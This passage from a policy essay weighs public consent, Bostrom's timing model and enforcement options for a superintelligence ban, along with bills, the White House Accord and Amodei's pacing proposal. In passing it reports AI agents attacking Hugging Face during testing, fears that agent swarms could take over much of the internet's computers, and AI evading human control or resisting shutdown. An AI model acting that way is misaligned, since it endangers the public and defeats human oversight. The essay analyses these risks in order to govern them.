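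The AI Policy Institute's survey is useful because it gave the same voters several versions of the choice. While 82% agreed that companies should wait for control, only 21% chose a ban on systems more powerful than today's when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, which 66% preferred. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation.

Support for a ban can be 21% or 63%, depending on the other options offered. The voters weren't necessarily inconsistent. The standards included safeguards to stop AI from evading human control, so a voter could reasonably have thought they would achieve the ban's purpose. The ban also covered any system more powerful than today's, including systems well short of superintelligence.

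The question's format probably inflated the 82%. People tend to agree with statements, especially sensible-sounding ones, and this one mentioned no competing benefit. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so many respondents must have supported both. The institute's next poll, in February 2026, asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between opposing statements. They preferred human control to speed by eight to one, according to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. This is unsurprising, since few people would choose to go faster if it meant giving up control.

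Polls also conflict on rivalry with China, so a legislator could honestly cite them in favor of either careful or rapid development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reported that in Politico's poll, majorities in several countries accepted falling behind if that made AI safer. Yet most people in the CBS survey thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

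Poll results also depend on who answers. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that people volunteer to join, and found that concern rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over. AP-NORC instead found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% of adults under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The questions differed, but earlier research by Pew found that volunteer panels are especially unreliable for young adults, so the other two polls deserve more trust on this point.

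### Whether the public knows enough to decide

In a 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, respondents who knew more about what AI could already do were more cautious about superhuman AI. Among those who scored highest on this knowledge, 72% wanted superhuman AI never or only once it was safe, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. The high scorers were also keener on some of the benefits, such as curing diseases, so they weren't simply hostile to AI. These results are relevant because some critics doubt that public opinion about superintelligence means much, given that most people couldn't explain how a language model works.

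This evidence is weaker than it looks. The quiz asked whether AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, and the pollster counted "yes" as correct. Worried people were more likely to answer "yes", so the score partly measures worry. People who work with AI were also less worried. About 52% of them supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavy regulation, so many evidently supported both.

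A patient can consent to a drug without understanding pharmacology, but her doctor has to explain the main risks, the likely benefits and the alternatives, and tell her if specialists disagree. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) tries something similar with surveys, briefing people on an AI policy problem before asking what they think. For superintelligence, an honest briefing would include informed estimates of the danger, which range from under 1% to about 50%.

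People's agreement means little if they still don't understand what they are agreeing to, and a company can't treat their ignorance as permission. A legislature can also leave the technical judgement to experts, which many people seem to prefer. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by technology companies.

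### Consent from people whom AI can persuade

A conversation with an AI chatbot can change people's political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study with nearly 77,000 participants, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the techniques that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

A company seeking permission to build a superintelligence could have its existing models talk to millions of voters, each with arguments chosen to suit the listener. A legislature shouldn't rely on a change in opinion produced by misleading voters, just as doctors can't rely on consent they obtained by misleading a patient. Campaigners for a ban could use the same tools, so any rules on this would have to cover them too. AI can also distort the measurement of consent, because programs can now fill in online surveys and pass most of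 the checks meant to catch them.

A legislature could turn "buy-in" into a workable test by combining several forms of consent. Before licensing a superintelligent system, it would publish the risk estimate and the exact question, then convene an assembly that heard from both sides in person. The legislature's own vote would need more than a simple majority, as constitutional amendments often do. Independent pollsters would ask the public the same question before and after the campaign, preferably with some face-to-face interviews. A sudden swing would be a reason to investigate before going ahead. Permission should lapse if scientists later found the risk was higher than voters had believed.

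Judging public consent would depend most on the legislature's vote. This reliance is a weakness because about 4 in 10 Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI.

### Whether anyone asked about earlier technologies

Nobody held a referendum on cars or the internet, and critics of requiring public consent think it is unfair to start with superintelligence. But Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* complained in 2023 that a few chief executives had decided for everyone that AGI should exist. It reported a poll in which 63% of American voters thought regulation should actively aim to prevent superintelligence.

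Governments sought public consent more often than people remember, though the critics are partly right. In Victorian Britain, most railway lines needed their own Act of Parliament, and landowners along the route could object before a committee. People saw the harm from cars early and responded with speed limits, driving tests and seat belts. They could give or withhold consent gradually because no early crash threatened everybody.

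The atomic bomb is a closer precedent. Before the first test, in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that it couldn't, and went ahead without telling the public that the question had come up. They were right, and wartime secrecy explains why they didn't consult the public. But few people would now want a private company to settle a question like that on its own, especially without a theory as reliable as the physicists had.

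### The people who would lose from a ban

A ban also affects people who never agreed to it, including investors, engineers and, with the strongest complaint, patients whose cures would arrive too late. If building superintelligence needs everyone's consent, it seems only fair that banning it should too. But neither choice would ever get everyone's consent, so neither could be legitimate, even though one of them has to happen.

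One solution is to prefer the ban because a legislature can repeal it. Repeal wouldn't help anyone who dies while the ban is in force, so this is a better argument for a ban with regular votes on whether to keep it than for a permanent one.

Nozick thought that people who gain from a prohibition must sometimes compensate those it disadvantages. If society forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, for example, it should help with the cost of getting around, because driving is a normal part of life. The man with the revolver is owed nothing for having to put it away. A company that wants to build superintelligence seems closer to him than to the driver, since hardly anyone else needs the freedom to build it. The patients never asked to endanger anybody, so a legislature could fairly offer them compensation, such as public money for medical research that uses the AI tools it still permits.

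## Counting the cost of waiting

About 173,000 people die every day, according to Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2025), which uses United Nations figures. Most die of disease or the effects of old age. If a superintelligence could prevent those deaths, every condition that delayed it would mean more people died. About 31 million people would die in the six months a scientific panel might take to reach a finding.

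Drug regulators have faced the same complaint. In October 1988, AIDS activists besieged the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration because they expected to die before it approved the drugs they needed. They had a good case, and the agency later began approving drugs for deadly diseases sooner. But a patient who took an untested AIDS drug risked only her own life, while an untested superintelligence could endanger other people too.

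### Bostrom's case for an early launch

Nick Bostrom, who did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, has since made the most detailed case against long delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation will probably die of the disease. He therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, where people who decline to play are safe.

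He counts only the interests of people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, so people live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Launching now is better than never launching if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance of failure, and this is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, *x* would have to be below 33%.

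Few people want to wait forever, though, so a more useful model compares launching now with launching later, when safety research has reduced the danger. Let *p* be the chance that a launch kills everyone and *r* the rate at which research reduces it. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and *m*<sub>1</sub> the chance after a successful launch. Bostrom's equations then reduce to a simple rule. It is worth waiting longer as long as

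*rp* > *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*) − *m*<sub>1</sub>

The left side is how much another year of research cuts the risk. The right side is roughly the chance of dying in that year and so missing a launch that would have succeeded. Bostrom sets *m*<sub>0</sub> at 1/40, or 2.5%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the left side is about 2.1 percentage points and the right side about 1.9, so a short wait is barely worthwhile.

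The table shows the best delay when research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. Each row includes the changes made in the rows above it.

| Version of the model | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People value each future year 3% less than the one before | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
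| Extra years matter less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

If the initial risk is 5%, launching at once is best in all four versions. In the basic version, very fast research shortens the wait because it soon makes the launch safe enough. If research makes no progress, waiting achieves nothing, so launching at once is best even with a 95% chance of killing everyone.

Launching is still dangerous even after the delays that look cautious. In the bottom row, the risk at launch is 18% if it started at 20%, and 21% if it started at 50%.

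Bostrom also considers when to pause, and suggests developing AGI quickly and then slowing down before release. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help with the work. In one scenario, AGI would normally take ten years to arrive and the initial risk is 20%. If the builders could control the pace, they would do best to develop it as fast as possible and then pause for 1.3 years before releasing it.

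He then adds safety tests, so that the launch date depends on their results. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and cut the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait by two years, because a system that keeps passing can be released sooner. These results give some support to the Statement's approach of waiting for evidence rather than for a date. Bostrom accepts that a rule requiring developers to meet safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but doubts that anyone could specify the standards precisely enough.

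### Weak points in the model

The model overstates how many people die during a short delay. If everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, more than 200 million people die in the first year. That is over three times the actual number, which is about 62 million by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. The error comes from converting an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant yearly risk, when most people's risk is low now and will rise as they age.

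His results change a lot with the actual death rate of about 0.77% a year. The right side of the rule falls from 1.9 points to about 0.5, and the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to roughly ten years. With a 5% risk, an immediate launch would still be best at that rate of progress. But if research halved that 5% risk every year, the best delay would rise from about seven months to more than two years.

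The advice to build quickly and pause late has a different problem, which is that it assumes researchers can safely study a finished system before releasing it. But OpenAI was still testing the agents when they attacked Hugging Face. If the danger starts during testing, a pause between building and release comes too late, and the Statement's signatories are right to want their conditions met earlier.

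The model also measures welfare and mostly leaves out what people want. In a comment on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that people love their parents as well as their children, and that AI could help explain the world to them. He added that the person-affecting view isn't his considered position but may be one part of a better one.

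In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom suspects that most people would be baffled by an offer to live to 1,000 in return for even a 1% chance that AI kills them in 2030. He is probably right about their reaction, though a patient with a year to live might accept. He also objects that the paper leaves out consent, which a surgeon would need from a heart patient.

Haggstrom fears that company leaders will use the paper to justify moving faster. At least one of them, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026), has read it. He writes in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, that according to the paper, a pause might make sense at the very end of development but would be risky.

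### A simpler break-even

A legislator can test the objection without guessing how long people will live. Suppose *N* people are alive, and *D* of them would die during a one-year delay whom superintelligence would have saved. If the delay reduces by *d* the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, it saves *dN* lives on average. Among people alive now, the delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if *d* is greater than *D*/*N*.

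With about 62 million deaths a year and 8.2 billion people, *D*/*N* is 0.76%. Statistics Times gives 63.14 million deaths for 2025, and its *World population* gives 8.23 billion people, which raises the figure to 0.77%. *All countries*, from France's national institute for demographic studies (INED), lists 2026 death rates that average 0.76% across Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America, where about 95% of people live.

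If superintelligence would prevent every death, a year's delay has to cut the risk by more than 0.77 percentage points to save lives on balance. If it would prevent only a fifth of deaths, the threshold is 0.15 points. The calculation holds even if cures arrive gradually, because a year's delay pushes each one back by about a year.

The smaller the risk, the larger the share of it that a year's work has to remove to justify the wait. If the risk is 4%, the share is about a fifth, and if it is 1%, the share is more than three quarters. Below 0.77%, even removing the whole risk would not justify a year's delay on these terms.

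The same sum limits how long a delay can last, even if it removes the danger completely:

| Initial risk of killing everyone | Longest worthwhile delay if superintelligence would prevent every death | If it would prevent a fifth of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3 years | 6.5 years |
| 4% | 5 years | 26 years |
| 10% | 13 years | 65 years |

These limits are a problem for both opponents of waiting and supporters of a long halt. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Even a 5% risk of killing everyone could justify waiting about six years if superintelligence would prevent every death. But Scher and colleagues think a halt lasting decades may be necessary, and that is hard to defend by counting the lives of people alive today unless superintelligence would save far fewer of them than its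 supporters hope.

### Changing whose lives count, and for how much

The break-even calculation counts all present lives equally, leaves out future ones and treats killing people the same as failing to save them. The next table changes one of these assumptions at a time. The weights are only examples, and superintelligence prevents every death except where noted.

| Assumption | Reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
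|---|---|
| All present lives count equally | 0.77 percentage points |
| Someone dying now counts double | 1.5 points |
| Killing is ten times as bad as failing to save | 0.08 points |
| Superintelligence adds ten years to the lives of the dying, and a catastrophe takes 40 years from everyone | 0.19 points |
| All possible future people count as much as present ones | Less than a millionth of a point |

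**Future generations.** Bostrom made the classic argument for counting future generations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated that if humanity could settle other star systems, each second of delay would lose the chance of at least 100 trillion human lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because stars last for billions of years and a delay loses only a tiny part of the future that extinction would lose entirely. He calculated that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

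That conclusion changes if something else might destroy humanity during the wait and superintelligence could prevent it. Binder (2021) compared these risks in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Suppose the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, and safety research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year. Waiting then makes sense until the AI risk has fallen to about 1%, when another year of research would reduce it by only 0.1 percentage points, no more than the risk of waiting that year. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk, which is a reason not to leave the decision to them.

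Neither extreme seems right. One of the paper's readers objected that the person-affecting view would have told earlier generations to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality. If they had done so, we would probably not exist. But someone who counts every possible future person equally would have to let everyone now alive die of curable diseases for a tiny reduction in risk. A legislator might instead give humanity's survival an additional value equal to, say, the lives of everyone alive today. That would roughly halve the break-even, to 0.38 points.

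**People who are dying now.** Many people think we should give extra weight to those who are worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose if it fails and less time to wait for better odds. That seems right for an 85-year-old woman with cancer. It is less clear for a poor five-year-old, who may have 60 years to lose and would be among the last to get an expensive treatment.

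**Killing and failing to save.** A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to give his organs to five patients, even if they will die without them. By the same reasoning, a company that wipes out humanity does something worse than one that develops a cure too slowly. But a government that bans superintelligence isn't quite like the surgeon, because it stops other people from attempting a rescue. If it banned a cure it knew was safe, it would be largely to blame for the deaths. It has a much better excuse for banning superintelligence, because that rescue might kill everyone else.

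Counting years of life lost rather than deaths makes waiting look better, because a cure for heart disease might give an 80-year-old ten more years, while a catastrophe would take about 40 from the average person. The effect grows as people die later in life, and the United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to occur at 80 or over by the late 2050s, up from 17% in 1995. But if superintelligence could make old people young again, an 80-year-old who died during the delay would lose as many years as a child, and the break-even would return to roughly 0.7 points.

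Some people think that years beyond a normal lifespan matter little. Bostrom accepts that this view would justify much longer delays, but he suspects that people who hold it are confusing old age with illness and loneliness. He cites a study in which most hospital patients aged 80 and over wanted to go on living even in poor health. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

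### What superintelligence would add

The harm of waiting depends on what superintelligence could do that lesser systems couldn't. If other AI would prevent half of the deaths anyway, only the other half would be due to the delay, and the break-even falls from 0.77 points to 0.38. None of the three conditions would stop a company from building a program that predicts protein structures or finds new antibiotics. The proposals for tool AI would allow even very capable research assistants, as long as people decided what to do with the results.

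Bostrom doubts that systems short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach people around the world. But the same obstacles would slow a superintelligence's treatments. Finding out whether a drug lets 80-year-olds live to 100 takes up to 20 years, however clever its inventor. A superintelligence might predict the results so well that regulators needed fewer trials, but they would first have to learn that they could trust its predictions.

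Many deaths also have causes that more intelligence wouldn't remove. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, although doctors have been able to cure most cases for decades. The main obstacles are poverty, weak health services and courses of treatment that are too long for some patients to finish. Research into shorter treatments would help, but so would more money and more clinics.

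*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter, argues more broadly that the benefits of superintelligence are too uncertain to justify large risks. It says problems like poverty and climate change persist because solving them requires many people to act against their short-term interests. A cleverer plan might not persuade them, and it would also have to be morally acceptable and arrive in time.

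This is convincing for climate change, where engineers already know many ways to cut emissions. It is less convincing for ageing, because nobody knows how to reverse it and a treatment wouldn't need a global agreement, since each patient could decide to take it. The chapter also relies on doubts from 2024 and earlier about whether current methods can lead to human-level AI, and those doubts are weaker now. If superintelligence turned out to be impossible, a ban on it would be unnecessary, though it wouldn't harm patients.

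Reversing ageing is therefore probably the best example of something superintelligence might achieve and lesser systems might not. It may require discoveries across so many parts of biology that human researchers with good tools would take a century to make them. Bostrom also hopes superintelligence would help prevent wars and defend against biological weapons. But a specialised system could develop a defence against a new virus, and preventing wars would depend on governments taking the superintelligence's advice.

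Progress from less capable AI systems would also make waiting less harmful. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is available now, the initial risk is 50% and the best pause is 1.3 years. If medicine first cut everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would rise to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with an annual discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. Governments that want time to make superintelligence safe therefore have a strong reason to fund medical AI in the meantime.

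### Whether anyone uses the time

A delay saves lives only if somebody uses it to make superintelligence safer. If a legislature banned development for five years and funded no safety research, about 300 million people would die in that time, and the eventual launch might be as dangerous as before.

A pause could even be more dangerous than continuing. Bostrom warns that chips and methods could keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when it ended. People would also have had less chance to learn from weaker systems. A pause that came too early could make the public less willing to accept another when it was needed, or could quietly become permanent. These are good reasons to limit the growth of computing power during a pause and to review progress at set times.

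Nobody can measure the risk accurately enough to tell whether a year's work lowered it by 0.77 points. A reviewer could still check whether new methods made systems less likely to evade their restrictions, and whether human overseers caught more planted faults. If several years passed without such improvements, launching at once would be the better choice under Bostrom's basic model, even if the risk were very high. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations, or to the difference between killing people and failing to save them, would have good reason to keep waiting and try a different line of research.

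## Judging whether the conditions can be enforced

Calculations of what people would lose by waiting assume that everybody stops development once a legislature orders a delay. If a company continued in secret or a rival country openly, people would lose the benefits of superintelligence for a while and still face much of the danger.

### What a prohibition would have to do

Scher and colleagues, four researchers at MIRI, describe in detail how the Statement's prohibition could work in practice. They think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so they would stop development well short of one. In their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join over time, and would be the first members of its governing council.

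The coalition would forbid training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is strict enough that nobody could legally repeat the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. People could keep using existing models. S. 2938, the US Senate bill with a computing threshold, classes a system as "advanced" only at 100 times the coalition's limit.

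To enforce the limit, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. It would find them through supply-chain records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and track new chips as factories produced them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored building.

That number seems well chosen. An H100 can do at best roughly 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would take about two years to reach the forbidden size, while a hidden warehouse with 1,000 would take 12 days. The 16 chips would reach the lower limit in about a week, so a small unapproved run would be easy to hide. About 60 hidden rooms with 16 chips each, linked over the internet, could in theory match the warehouse, though slow connections would slow them down.

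Inspectors would check whether the chips in the monitored buildings were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking, which would allow fewer inspections and give the owners more freedom. Countries could also demand inspections of suspicious sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its members a similar right, but none used it in the treaty's first 25 years, so routine inspections would probably matter more.

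Research is harder to police than chips. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given ability each year. After ten years, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would produce what takes about 10<sup>27</sup> today, and the limit would no longer protect anybody. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They cite restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents, but those don't always work. In 1979 the US government got a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. An improvement to a training method may be only a few lines of code, and thousands of people would understand it.

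Scher and colleagues expect the two superpowers to persuade nearly every country to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and to use economic sanctions against those that still refuse. Sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Blocking the supply of parts to a data centre with thousands of chips would be easier, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. But a coalition facing a determined state might eventually have to choose between tolerating the project and attacking it.

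Parts of the machinery exist already, mostly for other purposes:

| Task | What the plan requires | What existed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find large training runs | A ban above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and approval above 10<sup>22</sup> | EU developers must notify the authorities of general-purpose models above 10<sup>25</sup>, but may train them |
| Track chips | A record of where all advanced chips are | US export controls, which smugglers have evaded |
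| Inspect data centres | Inspectors with a right of entry | Outside evaluators at a few companies, by invitation |
| Restrict research | Legal bans on dangerous AI research | Secrecy laws for nuclear weapons, with no real equivalent for AI methods |
| Deter states that refuse | Sanctions by a coalition | Ordinary sanctions, but no agreement to use them over AI |

Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they admit that the political will is missing. They also acknowledge that countries would forgo some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the agreement could open some paths to authoritarian rule.

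### Dean Ball's objection

Ball thought that last drawback was decisive. He had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan before leaving the White House in 2025, and he criticised the Statement as soon as it appeared, in an exchange thezvi recorded.

Ball understood the Statement's conditions as "until proven safe", and he didn't see how existing research could continue under them. He also objected that a prohibition works only if it covers every country, so somebody must be able to stop any government or company on Earth. On thezvi's account, Ball and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who endorsed his view, thought this meant a "global organization with essentially unchecked power", and that this would be worse than the danger. Ball added that once anyone spelled the policy out, it "would not feel nice to sign".

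Scott Alexander doubted that the policy had to take that form, and asked why Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. His question is a good reply, because a superintelligence nobody could control would also have unchecked power. Thezvi similarly argued that if the only alternative is to build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible, that isn't a good policy to sign either.

Another participant, Simeon, argued that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power, and that a developer can show a product is safe before building it. He thought the arrangement Ball feared was far more centralised than safety required. Thezvi agreed with most of this but doubted that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe. He would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most things, because never building it would also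 have large downsides.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, was surprised that Ball would have stayed silent about a permanent ban. He had assumed that the Statement's organisers added the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. He signed because he thought the sentence was common sense, though he accepted that it needed much more work to become a policy. He also remembered colleagues at OpenAI saying that they had to "sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and not let them build it.

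The plan by Scher and colleagues offers a concrete test of Ball's fear. The council wouldn't have unchecked power over the United States or China, since each would verify the other's conduct independently and could presumably leave. Other countries would have much less protection. A university in Brazil with 20 advanced chips, for example, would have to accept inspectors under rules written by two foreign governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades without becoming a world government, but it polices far fewer places, and most people have no use for enriched uranium. So Ball exaggerated, but a legislator who supports a treaty should insist on council votes for smaller countries and a way to appeal the council's decisions.

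A step-by-step rule modelled on Fermi's reactor test would address much of his point about research. Scher and colleagues would also leave small training runs unrestricted, and researchers could still study existing models.

Ball prefers practical, incremental work to grand declarations. By November 2026 he was, in the blogger Zvi's summary, "against handing off the future to AIs". That puts him close to the signatories on what to avoid, but he may still think a worldwide ban is the wrong way to prevent it.

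### Whether China would go ahead

The most common objection to any ban is that rivals would ignore it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeats this objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argues, democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

The objection is serious for a ban by the United States alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Americans would then have given up their influence over the technology for a short delay. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the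 United States and China both stopped, somebody else would catch up in only a couple of years.

These figures may make the Chinese threat look more immediate than it is. Catching up is easier than going first because a follower can copy methods that already work. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if we judge it by whether China would push the frontier much further itself. A Chinese company that caught up after six months might then advance more slowly than the Americans would have.

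Governments could also lengthen the lead. Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and to cut off remote access to data centres from there, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Zvi reports that he supports three bills, including the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips sold abroad to have some way to verify their location. A treaty would need this too. But the same controls that allow more time for caution may persuade China that the United States is only trying to win.

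The race is also a poor reason to build something nobody can control. The campaigner Tristan Harris, who signed the Statement, argued that neither side wins if it builds such a system. If American and Chinese superintelligences would both escape control, it hardly matters which comes first. Someone who gives the American one a 5% chance of escaping and the Chinese one a 30% chance has a real argument for racing, but needs to explain why the risks differ. Companies in both countries use broadly similar training methods, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American.

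Harris also pointed to an understanding President Biden and President Xi reached in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is encouraging, but it required little of either side and included no inspections. China's more recent statements are hard to interpret, because a government could make them whether it meant to race or wanted a treaty. Xi has said that AI will "always remain under human control", and after Amodei's September essay a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). This uncertainty is why Scher and colleagues devote so much of their plan to verification, and why verification would have to cover military projects as well as companies.

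### The bills in Congress and Parliament

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 is in committee in both the Senate (S. 5493) and the House (H.R. 10538), according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The temporary pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times the limit Scher and colleagues propose.

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Orlando Advocate, reprinting the sponsors' release, compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as legal action that dissolves the company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. That should deter a firm like Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion in the largest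 initial public offering on record. But a long prison sentence does little if nobody detects the offence, and it can't reach a laboratory abroad. Because the bill's definition is so loose, the threat of prison could also deter people from harmless research.

Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Landes reports that Democrats have since won both chambers in the November midterms. All pending bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as quoted in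 Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so he may not have a view on the systems the bill would ban, but he plainly doesn't want new restrictions.

Voters in some places have been stricter than Congress. Landes counts about 45 local ballot measures on data centres at the midterms, and roughly 33 restrictive ones passed. Most of those voters were worried about electricity bills and noise. Such measures can delay the data centres that large training runs need, but may only move construction to another county.

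In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Alex Sobel's bill. His government replied that it wasn't the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Parliament had scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November. MPs apparently never reached Sobel's bill, since an article published five days later was headlined *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). This happens to most backbenchers' bills, and without the government's support, Sobel's has very little chance of becoming law.

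Burnham nonetheless told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the world was at a "tipping point", and that Britain would use its year leading the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester compact" on AI, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He wants human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent experts to assess how companies manage those risks, and benefits for the public. Leaders would sign the compact at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That is late if Christiano is even roughly right about the risk over the next year.

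### The White House Accord and the talks with China

The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments to laws. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to an Associated Press report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court could enforce it.

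A voluntary accord has some value, because a company may regret breaking a public promise to the president, and auditors can develop methods that a later law could require. But the Accord is weakest against the companies that most need restraint. Amodei, who welcomed the Accord, argues that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, InfoCom reports.

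A few days earlier, after Trump's summit with Xi, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither arrangement limits what anyone may build. The incident channel could still help in an emergency, for example if an American company's agents broke into Chinese computers and Beijing had to decide quickly whether it was under attack. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and they signed their first treaty limiting nuclear arsenals nine years later.

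### Slowing down instead of stopping

Amodei's own proposal lies between the Accord and a ban. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, while outside evaluators confirm that they have. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next AI, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of more capable agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

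His second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law for the leading companies. The fullest summary, Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, gives five elements:

1. Companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a new model or use it internally, as well as before release.
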